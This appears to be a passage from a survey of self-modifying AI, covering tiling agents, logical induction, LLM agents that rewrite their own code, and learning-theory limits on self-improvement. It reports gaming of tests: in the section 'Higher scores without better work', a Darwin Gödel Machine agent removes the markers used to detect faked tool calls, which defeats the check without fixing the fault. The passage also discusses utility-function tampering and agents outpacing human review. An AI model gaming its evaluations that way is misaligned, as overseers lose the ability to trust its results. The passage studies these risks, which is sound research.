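A reasoner can prove the soundness of a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus reflection for T₀, and so on. A program that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. The tenth successor uses T₀ and can't approve another in this way.

This loss matters less for a reasoner with a limited life. If the clinic program replaced itself once a night for ten years, it would need about 3,650 levels, and a short definition could describe them all. But the designers would have to accept the top level without proof and choose the maximum number of replacements in advance. Each successor would also lose some theorems and might need longer proofs for others.

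Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, looked for a way to avoid this decline. They call an agent "tiling" if it approves the construction of very similar agents, as a tile repeats across a floor. They gave two ways to build an endless series of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive strength.

In one construction, all the agents use the same theory, which contains a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. Each agent proves that its goal will hold for κ more steps, and trusts its successor's proofs with κ − 1 in place of κ. Because κ has no stated value, the agents never count down to a known last step. However, the goal must be one that can hold for a limited number of steps. "No patient receives a lethal dose" fits this form better than "someone eventually cures this patient".

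The other construction uses an infinite series of theories. Each theory Tₙ includes the axiom that Tₙ₊₁ is sound, provided that none of the first n possible proofs derives a contradiction from standard set theory. An agent that uses Tₙ can check this condition and then trust a successor that uses Tₙ₊₁. If set theory is consistent, this can continue forever, but none of the agents can prove that it will. The condition has nothing to do with whether the successor reasons well about patients, so the construction is more a way around Löb's theorem than an explanation of why the trust is justified.

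Both constructions permit a proof of trust, but neither gives a practical limit on how long it takes to find the proof. They would help a reasoner with one second per question only if it found the proof in advance.

### Trust based on probability

An agent that accepts probable conclusions can avoid Löb's theorem in its usual form. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch results for agents that maximise expected utility and use updateless decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before it made any observations.

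If an agent chooses its whole policy at once, covering every possible observation, and its utility depends only on its outward behaviour, it never strictly prefers to modify itself. It could always choose a policy with the same behaviour and no modification. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions in a single calculation and never has to trust a later calculation. Choosing a whole policy at once is also impractical for a bounded reasoner, since 100 possible observations with two actions for each give about 10^30 policies.

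An agent that chooses one action at a time may have a good reason to modify itself. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent twice chooses between a green and a red button, with its memory of the first choice erased. It receives $10 if it chooses green both times, $5 if it chooses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the probability that its other choice is red is above two thirds, red has the higher expected payoff, although green both times would pay more. It would therefore benefit from modifying itself to choose green both times. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent doesn't prefer self-modification, assuming it never faces this kind of coordination problem, but they acknowledge that the result depends mostly on that assumption.

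They therefore also consider a more specific assumption, roughly that the agent expects its later choices to be at least as good as any it could force on itself now. *Tiling Without Omniscience* allows for errors in this expectation. If the agent misjudges its later choices by up to ε, it may prefer a modification by up to ε. It stops preferring modifications altogether only if the error shrinks to zero as it learns, for all the decisions it might modify. This is hard to guarantee for a reasoner that sees few cases of some diseases.

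*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. This is more realistic for a program that is reviewed every month, but it provides no assurance after that period.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, gives a reasoner probabilities for mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved or disproved. It treats these probabilities as prices for bets. The prices must be such that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. A reasoner that meets this standard comes to trust its later judgements. Ignoring some technical smoothing, if Pₙ is its probability on day n and m is a later day, then

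$$P_n\big(\varphi \mid P_m(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p$$

If the reasoner supposes that it will later be more than 90% confident in a statement, it should now be at least about 90% confident in the statement on that supposition. The sign ≳ means that any shortfall vanishes as n grows. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem because the reasoner never proves that its later conclusions are true. Unlike Roush's rule, which uses a record of errors to correct present confidence, this property is about agreement between present and future confidence.

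The known algorithm for logical induction is far too slow for practical use. The self-trust property holds only in the long run, with no general limit on how long the reasoner must wait before it is approximately true. It also covers only later probabilities from the same algorithm. If the clinic program replaced that algorithm overnight, it would need a separate argument that the replacement deserved the same trust.

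## Language-model agents that rewrite their own strategies and code

Recent AI agents that rewrite themselves consist of a language model and the ordinary code around it, which gives the model its instructions and tools and determines when to call it. The agents rewrite this code but not the model's weights. They test each change by running the new version on a set of problems, whereas a Gödel machine requires a proof that the change is useful. With this acceptance test, an agent can keep useful changes that nobody could prove useful, but it can also keep changes that only raise the score.

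### Writing a strategy for each question

*Experience-Guided Adaptation of Inference-Time Reasoning Strategies* (Stein, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes EGUR, a system that writes a reasoning strategy for each question before answering it. A strategy is a short program that specifies which calls to make to the language model, their order, and the instructions, tools and degree of randomness for each. For example, a strategy might call the model once, or call it ten times and take the most common answer.

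A component called the Guide reads the question and notes from earlier questions, then writes several candidate strategies (five in the main experiments). EGUR runs them all, and a verifier marks each answer right or wrong. A second component, the Consolidator, then updates the notes using the answers, the steps behind them, their costs and the verifier's marks. The notes contain a library of successful strategies and general lessons. The Consolidator also deletes outdated notes to limit their growth. EGUR returns the first strategy's answer and runs the others only to learn from them.

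EGUR can compare strategies more fairly by trying several on the same question. If it ran only one, a success might just mean that the question was easy. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the language model, trying five strategies per question gave better results on most tasks than trying one.

Stein and colleagues compared EGUR with three other agents. CodeAct always works the same way, writing and running code in a loop. The second agent is CodeAct with a searchable memory called Mem0, and the third, Dynamic Cheatsheet, adds a growing set of notes to every prompt. The tasks were logic puzzles (3-SAT), problems from a mathematics competition (AIME) and three kinds of question from a set of hard reasoning tests. The table gives each agent's accuracy with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on new questions after training.

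| Task | CodeAct | With Mem0 | Dynamic Cheatsheet | EGUR without notes | EGUR with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 79.4% | 86.7% | 78.8% | 88.1% | 99.2% |
| Competition mathematics | 48.3% | 46.7% | 34.4% | 54.2% | 55.6% |
| Film recommendation | 57.2% | 51.0% | 77.7% | 64.0% | 81.3% |
| Word sorting | 75.8% | 74.3% | 68.3% | 76.8% | 78.7% |
| Object counting | 85.2% | 85.3% | 90.1% | 88.8% | 99.3% |

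The last two columns separate the benefit of experience from the benefit of writing a new strategy each time. Experience added more than 10 points on three tasks but hardly anything on competition mathematics or word sorting.

EGUR also learned cheaper strategies. After training, they cost $0.15 per logic puzzle and $0.28 per mathematics problem, compared with $0.40 and $0.81 for CodeAct. For object counting, EGUR switched from the code interpreter to a single call with detailed instructions, which was cheaper and more accurate. Dynamic Cheatsheet cost up to 111 times as much as EGUR because its notes made every prompt longer.

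These figures leave out the cost of writing the strategies and updating the notes, which is much of the cost of deciding what to compute. Training on 400 logic puzzles, with five strategies for each, also requires EGUR to run 2,000 strategies. At $0.15 per run, that would cost $300, which would take 1,200 later puzzles to recover at a saving of $0.25 each.

The results also depend on the language model. With two open models and three strategies per question, EGUR's accuracy during training was below CodeAct's in eight of ten comparisons. A weaker model may write strategies that are worse than a good fixed one. EGUR also needs a verifier that has the right answer or can check a proposed one, and many real tasks lack such a verifier.

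### The Darwin Gödel Machine

EGUR writes new strategies, but the code that writes them stays the same. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a programming agent that edits its own code, including the tools it uses for editing. The system starts with one simple agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
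2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes the change in a copy of its own code.
4. The copy attempts a set of programming tasks. If it still runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

A new agent can therefore join the archive with a lower score than its parent. The score affects only how likely the agent is to become a parent itself. If agent i solves a share α of its tasks and already has n working children, its weight in the draw is

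$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children has a weight of 0.10. One that solves 40% and has no children has a weight of 0.27, so the system is almost three times as likely to pick it.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The useful changes were fairly ordinary, such as replacing a specific piece of text instead of overwriting a whole file, or attempting a task several times and choosing the best result.

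Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed. When the first agent made all the changes, so that improved agents never worked on their successors, the best SWE-bench score was 39.0%. When the system always built on its best agent so far, it reached 39.7%, and when it kept only the latest working agent, it reached 23.0%. Removing the same parts also lowered scores on Polyglot.

The archive helps because a change can be useful later even if it lowers the score at first. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents. A test that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected both.

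The agents also became better at modifying themselves. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made all the changes. Changes that broke this ability wasted time and money but did no lasting damage, because the parent agent stayed in the archive.

This method uses far more resources than the clinic program has. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost $22,000, while a run without the archive or without improved modifiers cost about $10,000. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) therefore proposes scoring code changes before running them, a way to estimate the value of a trial in advance.

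### How much do the scores mean?

SWE-bench Verified turned out to be a flawed benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 of its 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of those 138 had tests that reject correct solutions, and leading models had seen some of the problems during training. The research organisation Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

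The rise from 20% to 50% probably still reflects a real improvement. The first and last agents used the same language model, so any solutions it had memorised were available to both, although better tools could have helped the model use them. The best SWE-bench agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the first agent's score, without having trained on it. However, the faulty tests may have led the system to undervalue some good changes.

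How much a change helps also depends on the language model. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%. But when Zhang and colleagues ran the best Polyglot agent, which had evolved with o3-mini, with two Claude models, it beat the first agent by only a little over one point.

Later systems have scored higher. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the Huxley-Gödel Machine, by Wenyi Wang and colleagues, judges a possible parent by the results of all its descendants, which fits the finding that an agent with a low score can have excellent descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 56.7% of 60 problems from SWE-bench Verified. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* reports 78.3% for a system by Liu and colleagues on a set of the same size.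 These systems used different language models, so the scores don't show which method of self-modification is best.

### Editing the procedure that makes the edits

The Darwin Gödel Machine can get better at modifying itself because self-modification is a programming task. An agent that became better at reviewing papers would not necessarily become better at rewriting its own code. The step in which o1 reads the logs is also fixed, and its instructions are specific to programming.

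In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the agent edit this step. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which changes the program, including the meta agent itself. Because the meta agent can change itself, there is no need for a third level to improve the second, a fourth to improve the third, and so on. Its initial instruction is little more than to modify any part of the code.

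The researchers ran hyperagents on two tasks at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions, which are formulas for scoring a simulated robot's behaviour while it learns to move. The table gives the median test score from five runs of 100 rounds each.

| Version | Paper review | Reward design |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, as designed for programming | 0.0 | 0.0 |
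| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted to each task by people | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with the first meta agent making all changes | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The full version did significantly better than every other version except the one that people had adapted, where the differences could be due to chance. On Polyglot, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. Making the improvement procedure editable therefore seems to replace the work of adapting it by hand, but these results don't show that it can do better than adapting by hand.

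The rise from 0 to 0.710 in paper review also exaggerates the improvement in judgement. The first agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format. Figures in one agent's notes imply that the conferences had accepted about half the papers, so random guesses in the right format would have scored about 0.5.

To test whether the improvement procedure itself had improved, the researchers moved the evolved hyperagents to a new task, grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. They kept each meta agent fixed for 50 rounds and measured how much it improved the task agent. The evolved hyperagents raised the score from 0 to 0.630. The gain was 0.620 with an evolved meta agent and the original task agent, but only 0.100 with an evolved task agent and the original meta agent.

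This is good evidence that the meta agents had learned something general, though part of what they learned may have been how to notice and fix a formatting error. The advantage was mainly speed. When hyperagents could keep changing everything for 200 rounds, those that started from evolved agents reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, which isn't a significant difference. The gain was also smaller when the starting point was an existing grading program that already scored 0.670, from which the best agent reached 0.700.

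### What the agents can edit

| System | What it can edit | What the designers hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| EGUR | Its strategies and notes | The language model, the instructions for the Guide and Consolidator, the verifier and the number of candidates |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code, including its tools and instructions | The language models, the log-reading step, the rule for picking parents, the archive, the benchmark and the sandbox |
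| Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta agent | The language model, the tasks, the scoring, the rule for picking parents in the main experiments and the sandbox |

The sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what the agent's code can reach and how long it can run.

Whether these systems modify themselves depends on what counts as the system. The language model alone does not modify itself, because its weights never change. An individual agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't quite modify itself either, because it changes a copy and the original stays in the archive. Live-SWE-Agent, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* also describes, is a clearer case of self-modification, because it changes its own tools while working on a problem.

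If the system is defined as a whole line of descendants, it rewrites its own code, but the rule that picks parents is outside it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model that proposes each change is also outside it, whereas in Hyperagents the proposals come from inside. The proposals, changes and selection all belong to the system only if it is defined as the whole pipeline, and even then the selection rule and the benchmark are fixed parts of it.

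Under Koch's classification, an edit to the meta agent is still a structural change because the evaluation criterion stays the same. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, cited in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), goes further by letting the evaluators evolve together with the agents.

### How much self-knowledge does a trial require?

An agent can test a change to its code with very little information about itself. It needs a copy of the code that it can change and run, and a way to score the result. Neither the agent nor the scorer needs an explanation of why a change helps, whereas a Gödel machine needs axioms about all its software and hardware.

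Self-knowledge matters more for choosing which changes to try. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs $350, so searching by random edits would be very expensive. The agents therefore base their changes on their own code and logs of their failures, which makes the changes reflexive in Koch's sense.

It is hard to tell how much the logs contribute. The 2025 experiments on the Darwin Gödel Machine include no run without the log-reading step. In the closest comparison, from *Hyperagents*, the median score in paper review rose from 0 to 0.590 when people rewrote the instructions for that step to suit each new task. So what the system looks for in its logs matters a lot, but this doesn't show how it would do without logs. Removing the notes from EGUR lowers its accuracy, but the notes combine information from the logs with costs and the verifier's marks.

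Some hyperagents also built their own record-keeping. One added code that stored every version's score and calculated whether recent versions were better than earlier ones. Another kept notes on its mistakes. In one note, it recorded that its latest version accepted 94% of papers and was right only 52% of the time, whereas an earlier version was right 61% of the time, and concluded that it had over-corrected for being too harsh. This higher-order judgement is useful because it identifies a bias and suggests which way to correct it. Zhang and colleagues think that such records explain much of the success on the new task, but they didn't test this by removing the records.

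### Higher scores without better work

An agent that can edit itself may raise its score by interfering with the measurement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* reports a case in which this happened while the system was being used to correct a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the prompt was very long, the model sometimes made up a tool call and its result instead of using the tool. The researchers added special markers to the log of every real tool call. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, it was imitating the log.

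One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 with changes that partly solved the problem, such as removing imaginary results from the text. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two changes. It had stopped writing the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the check found nothing wrong even though the underlying fault remained. Eurisko's self-crediting heuristic had raised its own worth in much the same way.

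The score alone could not reveal this, but the system had stored every code change, so the researchers could read the one that removed the markers. They had also hidden the checking code from the agents. They found that agents gamed the score more often when they could see this code, so hiding it helped but did not prevent all gaming.

The main experiments had a similar weakness. The log-reading model could see SWE-bench's private tests, so an agent could in principle have stored answers to specific problems. The researchers read the logs and code changes and found no sign of this. The improvement on Polyglot is further evidence against memorization, since stored answers to SWE-bench problems would not help there.

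Testing on new tasks can catch an agent that has merely adapted to its training tasks. In *Hyperagents*, the agents practised writing rewards that make a robot walk forward, but were finally tested on writing rewards that make it raise its body as high as possible. A reward for walking would have done badly. Similarly, *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* describes AIDE², a system that keeps a self-modification only after a hidden evaluation. New tasks are less helpful if they share a flaw with the old ones. If the clinic program learned to delete its records of missed pneumonias, its score would rise on new patients too.

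A score can also rise through luck. The best Polyglot agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks the system used to compare agents, but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. The first agent scored about 14% on both. Part of the gap between the best agent's two scores probably comes from choosing the highest of many noisy scores, a problem that grows with the number of trials.

People can read every change when a run produces 150 agents, as the experiment with the markers did. But in *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues warn that self-modifying systems could eventually change much faster than people can check them.

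## What theory says about imperfect agents that change themselves

If self-modifying systems come to change faster than people can check them, much will depend on how well they choose their modifications over a long series of changes. Theoretical results are reassuring for a perfectly rational agent in one mathematical model, but less so for agents that make small mistakes or learn from limited data.

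### A perfectly rational agent

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied an agent that makes two choices at each step: what to do in the world, and which policy will make its next choice. A policy is a complete rule for acting on whatever has happened so far, so the agent can replace its whole way of deciding at any moment. In a second version of the model, the agent picks its next utility function, and its next policy is the best one by that function. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less. From step t on, the agent's expected utility is

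$$V_t = E\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,u_k\right]\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0.9, each step counts for 10% less than the one before, and no policy can be worth more than 10.

Suppose the agent plays chess by typing its moves, and a bug lets it type a command that sets its utility function to 1 whatever happens. Everitt and colleagues compare three agents that would respond differently:

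- A "hedonistic" agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. It types the command, because every later position will then have the highest possible utility.
- An "ignorant" agent judges the future by its current utility function but predicts its actions as if its present policy would go on choosing them. It expects the same games with or without the command, so it may type it by accident.
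- A "realistic" agent also uses its current utility function, but predicts that its new policy will choose its later actions. It foresees that its successor would have no reason to win, so it doesn't type the command.

The main theorem concerns the realistic agent. If its first policy π₁ is optimal, then for every later policy πₜ and every history h that the agent actually reaches,

$$Q_1\big(h,\pi_t(h)\big)=Q_1\big(h,\pi_1(h)\big)$$

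where Q₁ is the expected utility of a choice by the original utility function. The agent may modify itself, but never in a way that lowers this value. The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose an optimal policy considers a successor that would act worse than π₁ after some observation. In the model every observation has a positive probability, so adopting this successor has a lower expected utility than keeping π₁, and an optimal policy won't choose it.

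Hibbard had already shown in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent which modifies itself only for a strict gain will never change its utility function. The newer theorem also covers ties, where the agent may modify itself but gains nothing by it.

The theorem assumes that the agent always finds the best choice and knows what each modification would do. It also assumes that a modification matters only through the actions it leads to, so a rewrite can't directly change the agent's utility or what it observes. The theorem uses the agent's own expectations, which may be wrong. Like the Gödel machine, the agent could still corrupt the information its utility function uses, for instance by making the chess program report false wins.

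### Four imperfections

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept this model but made the agent slightly imperfect in four ways. It may choose slightly suboptimal actions, have a slightly wrong utility function or an inaccurate model of its environment, or discount the future too heavily.

The table shows the most that each imperfection can make the agent lose from step t onwards, as judged at step t. The examples use γ = 0.9, so the agent can lose at most 10.

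| Imperfection | What the error ε measures | Largest loss from step t | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal choice | Expected utility lost at the first step | $\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$ | ε = 0.1: 0.1 at step 1, 10 at step 45 |
| Misaligned values | Error in the utility of any one step | $\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$ | ε = 0.01: 0.2 at every step |
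| Inaccurate model | Error in the probabilities of the next observation | $\frac{2}{1-\gamma}-\frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$ | ε = 0.01: 1.65 at every step |

For the fourth imperfection, let γ be the agent's discount factor and γ\* the correct one, which is larger. With k equal to −1/log₂ γ, rounded up, the largest loss is

$$A(\gamma_*)-\left(\frac{\gamma_*}{\gamma}\right)^{k-1}A(\gamma),\qquad\text{where}\quad A(x)=\frac{x^{k-1}(1+x)-1}{1-x}$$

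If the agent uses a discount factor of 0.9 when the correct one is 0.95, k is 7 and the loss can reach 8.5 out of a possible 20. Such an agent prefers seven good months followed by nothing, which it values at 5.2, to seven bad months followed by perfect results forever, which it values at 4.8. With the correct discount factor, the first option is worth 6.0 and the second is worth 14.0.

Only the first bound grows with time. The other three describe agents that choose perfectly according to slightly wrong information. Such an agent picks a successor that is best according to the same wrong information, so the error passes on without growing. A constant loss can still be large, as the impatient agent shows.

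The bounded reasoners in the earlier sections all choose suboptimally because they don't have time to compare all their options. Tětek and colleagues show that when an agent has several imperfections at once, its total loss is at most the sum of the four bounds, so the loss can grow exponentially whenever the agent's choices are imperfect.

### How a small error can grow

The exponential growth comes from discounting. At step 1, a loss of δ that begins at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ. If the agent's choices can be worse than the best by up to ε, it may accept any successor for which

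$$\gamma^{t-1}\delta\le\varepsilon,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}}$$

Suppose the clinic program earns up to one point a month, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, and each month it hands over to a new version of itself. The first 44 versions diagnose perfectly, and all later versions do nothing useful. The loss from those later versions, discounted to month 1, is 10 × 0.9^44, or about 0.097 points. This is less than ε, so a program that starts this series is choosing almost optimally. The discounted loss grows to 0.8 points at month 21, 2.3 at month 31, and 10 at month 45.

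This example follows a construction that Tětek and colleagues use to show that their bound can't be much lower. Making the program more accurate helps only a little. If ε falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the bound reaches a total loss at month 67 instead of month 45. The discount factor γ matters more. With an error of 1% of the maximum value, a total loss is possible from step 8 if γ is 0.5, and from step 460 if it is 0.99.

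The permitted error also allows an early failure in rare circumstances. If a certain test result has a 1% chance of appearing in the first month, the program could adopt a successor that fails forever after seeing it. The expected loss is 0.01 × 9, or 0.09 points. The bound on later losses therefore limits only the average across possible outcomes, and a particular clinic could do much worse.

### Which assumptions produce this result

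The deterioration matters only to someone who gives later months more weight than the agent does. The agent never loses more than ε in expectation, as measured from the first month. But designers often introduce discounting because it makes planning easier, even though patients in the fourth year matter as much as patients in the first. The program's discounted evaluation is then a poor guide to which successors are acceptable.

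In comparing self-modifying agents with agents that can't modify themselves, Tětek and colleagues also assume that the fixed agent stays within ε of the best choice at every step, while the self-modifying agent has to do so only at the start. Without this assumption, a fixed agent could also work well for 44 months and then stop, because its policy can take the date into account. The assumption is reasonable if ε comes from a fixed procedure, such as a search that always stops after one second. An unmodified program would then make errors of about the same size every month, while a modified one might have a worse search.

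The bounds also describe the worst case, in which errors can all point in the most harmful direction, the agent can make any modification at any time, and no one steps in to correct it. Tětek and colleagues do not claim that most agents would deteriorate this fast, and they suggest studying random errors next. They expect exponential deterioration in many other realistic models but haven't proved it.

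An agent that knew its choices were unreliable might be more reluctant to modify itself. But in this model the knowledge might not help, because the agent's reasoning about its own errors is subject to the same errors. A simple precaution is to accept a change only if its measured benefit exceeds the likely measurement error. Machine learning research has produced a rule of this kind, and a reason why a measured benefit is not enough.

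### Which hypotheses can a learner reach?

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study an agent that learns from examples and can change how it learns. They divide its possible changes into five "axes". (This is Charles Wang, not Pei Wang, who designed NARS.)

| Axis | What changes | In the diagnostic program | Effect on the hypotheses it can reach |
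|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | How it learns from errors, and when it stops | A new formula for adjusting the strength of a rule | None, if the available hypotheses stay the same |
| Representational | The hypotheses it can express | Rules that combine more symptoms | Can add to them directly |
| Architectural | How information flows between its parts | A new module that compares X-rays | Adds whatever the new structure can express |
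| Substrate | The computer and its memory | A move to a smaller machine | Usually none, but too little memory can make learning impossible |
| Metacognitive | Which changes it considers and accepts | A stricter acceptance test | Restricts them |

A hypothesis is a complete rule for labelling cases, such as one that marks every possible patient as having influenza or not. Wang and colleagues define G as the set of all hypotheses that would be available to the agent after any series of changes its policy might lead it to make. They measure the size of G by its VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that the hypotheses in G can label in every possible way. A high VC dimension means that G contains a hypothesis that fits almost any data, including noise.

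Their theorem is that the agent keeps distribution-free learnability if and only if

$$\mathrm{VC}(G)\le K\quad\text{for some finite } K$$

Learning is distribution-free if, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some number of examples is enough for every distribution of patients. To come within ε of the best hypothesis in G with probability 1 − δ, a learner needs roughly (K + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. If the VC dimension is infinite, no number of examples is enough for every distribution.

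The proof applies a standard theorem of learning theory to G. The new step is choosing G as the collection to measure, which matters in practice. Suppose the clinic program holds one hypothesis at a time and replaces it every night. Each night's collection contains one hypothesis, so its VC dimension is 0. But if the program could end up with any hypothesis, G has infinite VC dimension, and checking each new version separately would not reveal this.

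### Changing the method or the degree

In an example from Wang and colleagues, the learner labels a case by the sign of a polynomial. The input x is a number between −1 and 1, which could be a rescaled blood-test result:

$$h(x)=\mathrm{sign}\big(w_0+w_1x+w_2x^2+\dots+w_dx^d\big)$$

A polynomial of degree d can change sign at most d times. It can therefore label d + 1 patients with different test results in every possible way, but it cannot do this for d + 2, so the VC dimension is d + 1.

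Suppose the learner fits cubic polynomials by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps in the direction that reduces the error fastest. It then switches to a method that also uses how the slope is changing. The new method may find a good cubic sooner, but the learner still chooses among cubics, so the VC dimension is still 4. The guarantee still holds as long as the new method finds a cubic that fits the examples nearly as well as any other.

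Raising the degree adds hypotheses, so the best fit to past patients can only improve or stay the same, and each increase looks harmless or helpful. With 100 patients, a polynomial of degree 99 can match every label, even if someone assigned the labels by tossing a coin. A perfect fit is then no evidence about the next patient. If the designers cap the degree at 5 in advance, the learner can use any degree up to 5, and the VC dimension can never exceed 6.

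The theorem doesn't show that a self-improving agent will keep raising the degree. Wang and colleagues do prove that some agents would destroy their own learnability, but those agents have a utility function that explicitly rewards a higher VC dimension, and they can always choose a larger collection of hypotheses that fits at least as well. An agent that valued only fit would have no reason to go beyond degree 99 for the same 100 patients.

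An agent that crosses the boundary to an infinite VC dimension loses a guarantee that holds for every distribution, but it can still learn. Vladimir Vapnik's structural risk minimisation can learn with polynomials of every degree by penalising the higher ones, although the number of examples it needs depends on how complex the right answer is. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that large neural networks often predict far better than worst-case theory suggests.

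### The Two-Gate rule

To keep this guarantee, Wang and colleagues propose an acceptance test with two conditions, or "gates". The program first fits its current and proposed versions to a set of training cases. It then measures their error rates on separate validation cases. It accepts the new version only if

$$\hat R_V(h_{\text{new}})\le\hat R_V(h_{\text{old}})-(2\varepsilon_V+\tau)\qquad\text{and}\qquad H_{\text{new}}\subseteq G_K,\ \ \mathrm{VC}(G_K)\le K$$

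The first condition is a validation margin. The old version's error rate on the validation cases may be above its true error rate by up to ε_V, and the new version's may be below its true rate by up to the same amount. Requiring the measured rate to drop by at least 2ε_V + τ therefore ensures that the true rate drops by at least τ. The second condition is a capacity cap, under which every hypothesis in the new version's set, H_new, must belong to a collection G_K that the designers fixed in advance.

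The two conditions depend on each other because the possible measurement error grows with the cap. For n validation cases, it is of the order of

$$\varepsilon_V\approx\sqrt{\frac{K+\log(1/\delta_V)}{n}}$$

where δ_V is the accepted probability that the measurement error exceeds this limit. With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error rate by at least τ. The final version also does nearly as well as the best hypothesis in its own collection, if there are enough training cases. Since each change must bring a real gain, their number is limited too. If the program starts with an error rate of 30%, the best hypothesis under the cap has 10% and τ is 2 percentage points, it can accept at most ten changes.

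The program can use the same validation cases for any number of proposals, because ε_V covers every hypothesis under the cap at once. This addresses a weakness of benchmark-driven agents, whose best score out of many is partly luck. However, the designers must fix the cap and the margin before anyone sees the validation results.

For a program with little data, the margin may be too strict to be useful. Wang and colleagues leave the constant in the formula open. If it is 1, with cubic polynomials (K = 4) and δ_V = 0.05, then ε_V is about 0.26 for 100 validation cases, and the error rate would have to fall by more than 53 percentage points. A clinic program that is already right 80% of the time could never pass. With 10,000 cases, a fall of a little over 5 points would be enough.

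A cap is also hard to choose for agents that rewrite their own code. Limiting the code to K bits is one valid cap, because 2^K hypotheses have a VC dimension of at most K. But 10,000 characters of code at 8 bits each give a K of 80,000, and reducing ε_V to 0.05 would then take about 32 million validation cases, far more than the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Wang and colleagues say that practical systems will need tighter measures of capacity, and that finding measures that remain valid when an agent combines several changes is an open problem.

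### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee assumes that every case comes independently from one fixed distribution. If the clinic tests a change on patients from an influenza outbreak, the result doesn't guarantee an improvement after the outbreak ends. The cases must also be independent of the agent's choices. Analyzing a program that decides which patients to test, and learns only from those results, would require different mathematics.

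Wang and colleagues analyse one axis at a time, but changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the clinic program has a table of past patients that holds at most ten entries and that no rule uses yet. Adding rules that look up entries would let the program memorise at most ten patients, and enlarging the table alone would change no diagnosis. With both changes, the program could memorise every patient it sees and fit any data. The cap therefore has to apply to everything the agent could reach by combining its changes.

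The theory also accounts for the number of examples but not for running time. The Two-Gate guarantee assumes that the program finds the hypothesis that best fits its training cases. When there are many symptoms, finding the best rule can take far too long, even among rules of a simple kind. If the program uses a hypothesis whose error on the training cases is 3 points above the minimum, the guarantee for the final version weakens by 3 points. Tětek and colleagues cover the opposite case, in which agents choose imperfectly but have nothing to learn from examples. Neither model describes a reasoner that, like the clinic program, is short of both data and time.

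### Can the agent still learn from correction?

A learner can satisfy the capacity condition by becoming too simple. If the clinic program could only answer "influenza", its VC dimension would be 0, and it would always find its best available hypothesis because it would have only one. The validation margin would normally prevent such a change, but it would not stop the program from losing only its ability to recognise a disease that none of the validation patients had, such as tuberculosis. If a patient with that disease then arrived, the program might be unable to learn from a doctor's correction.

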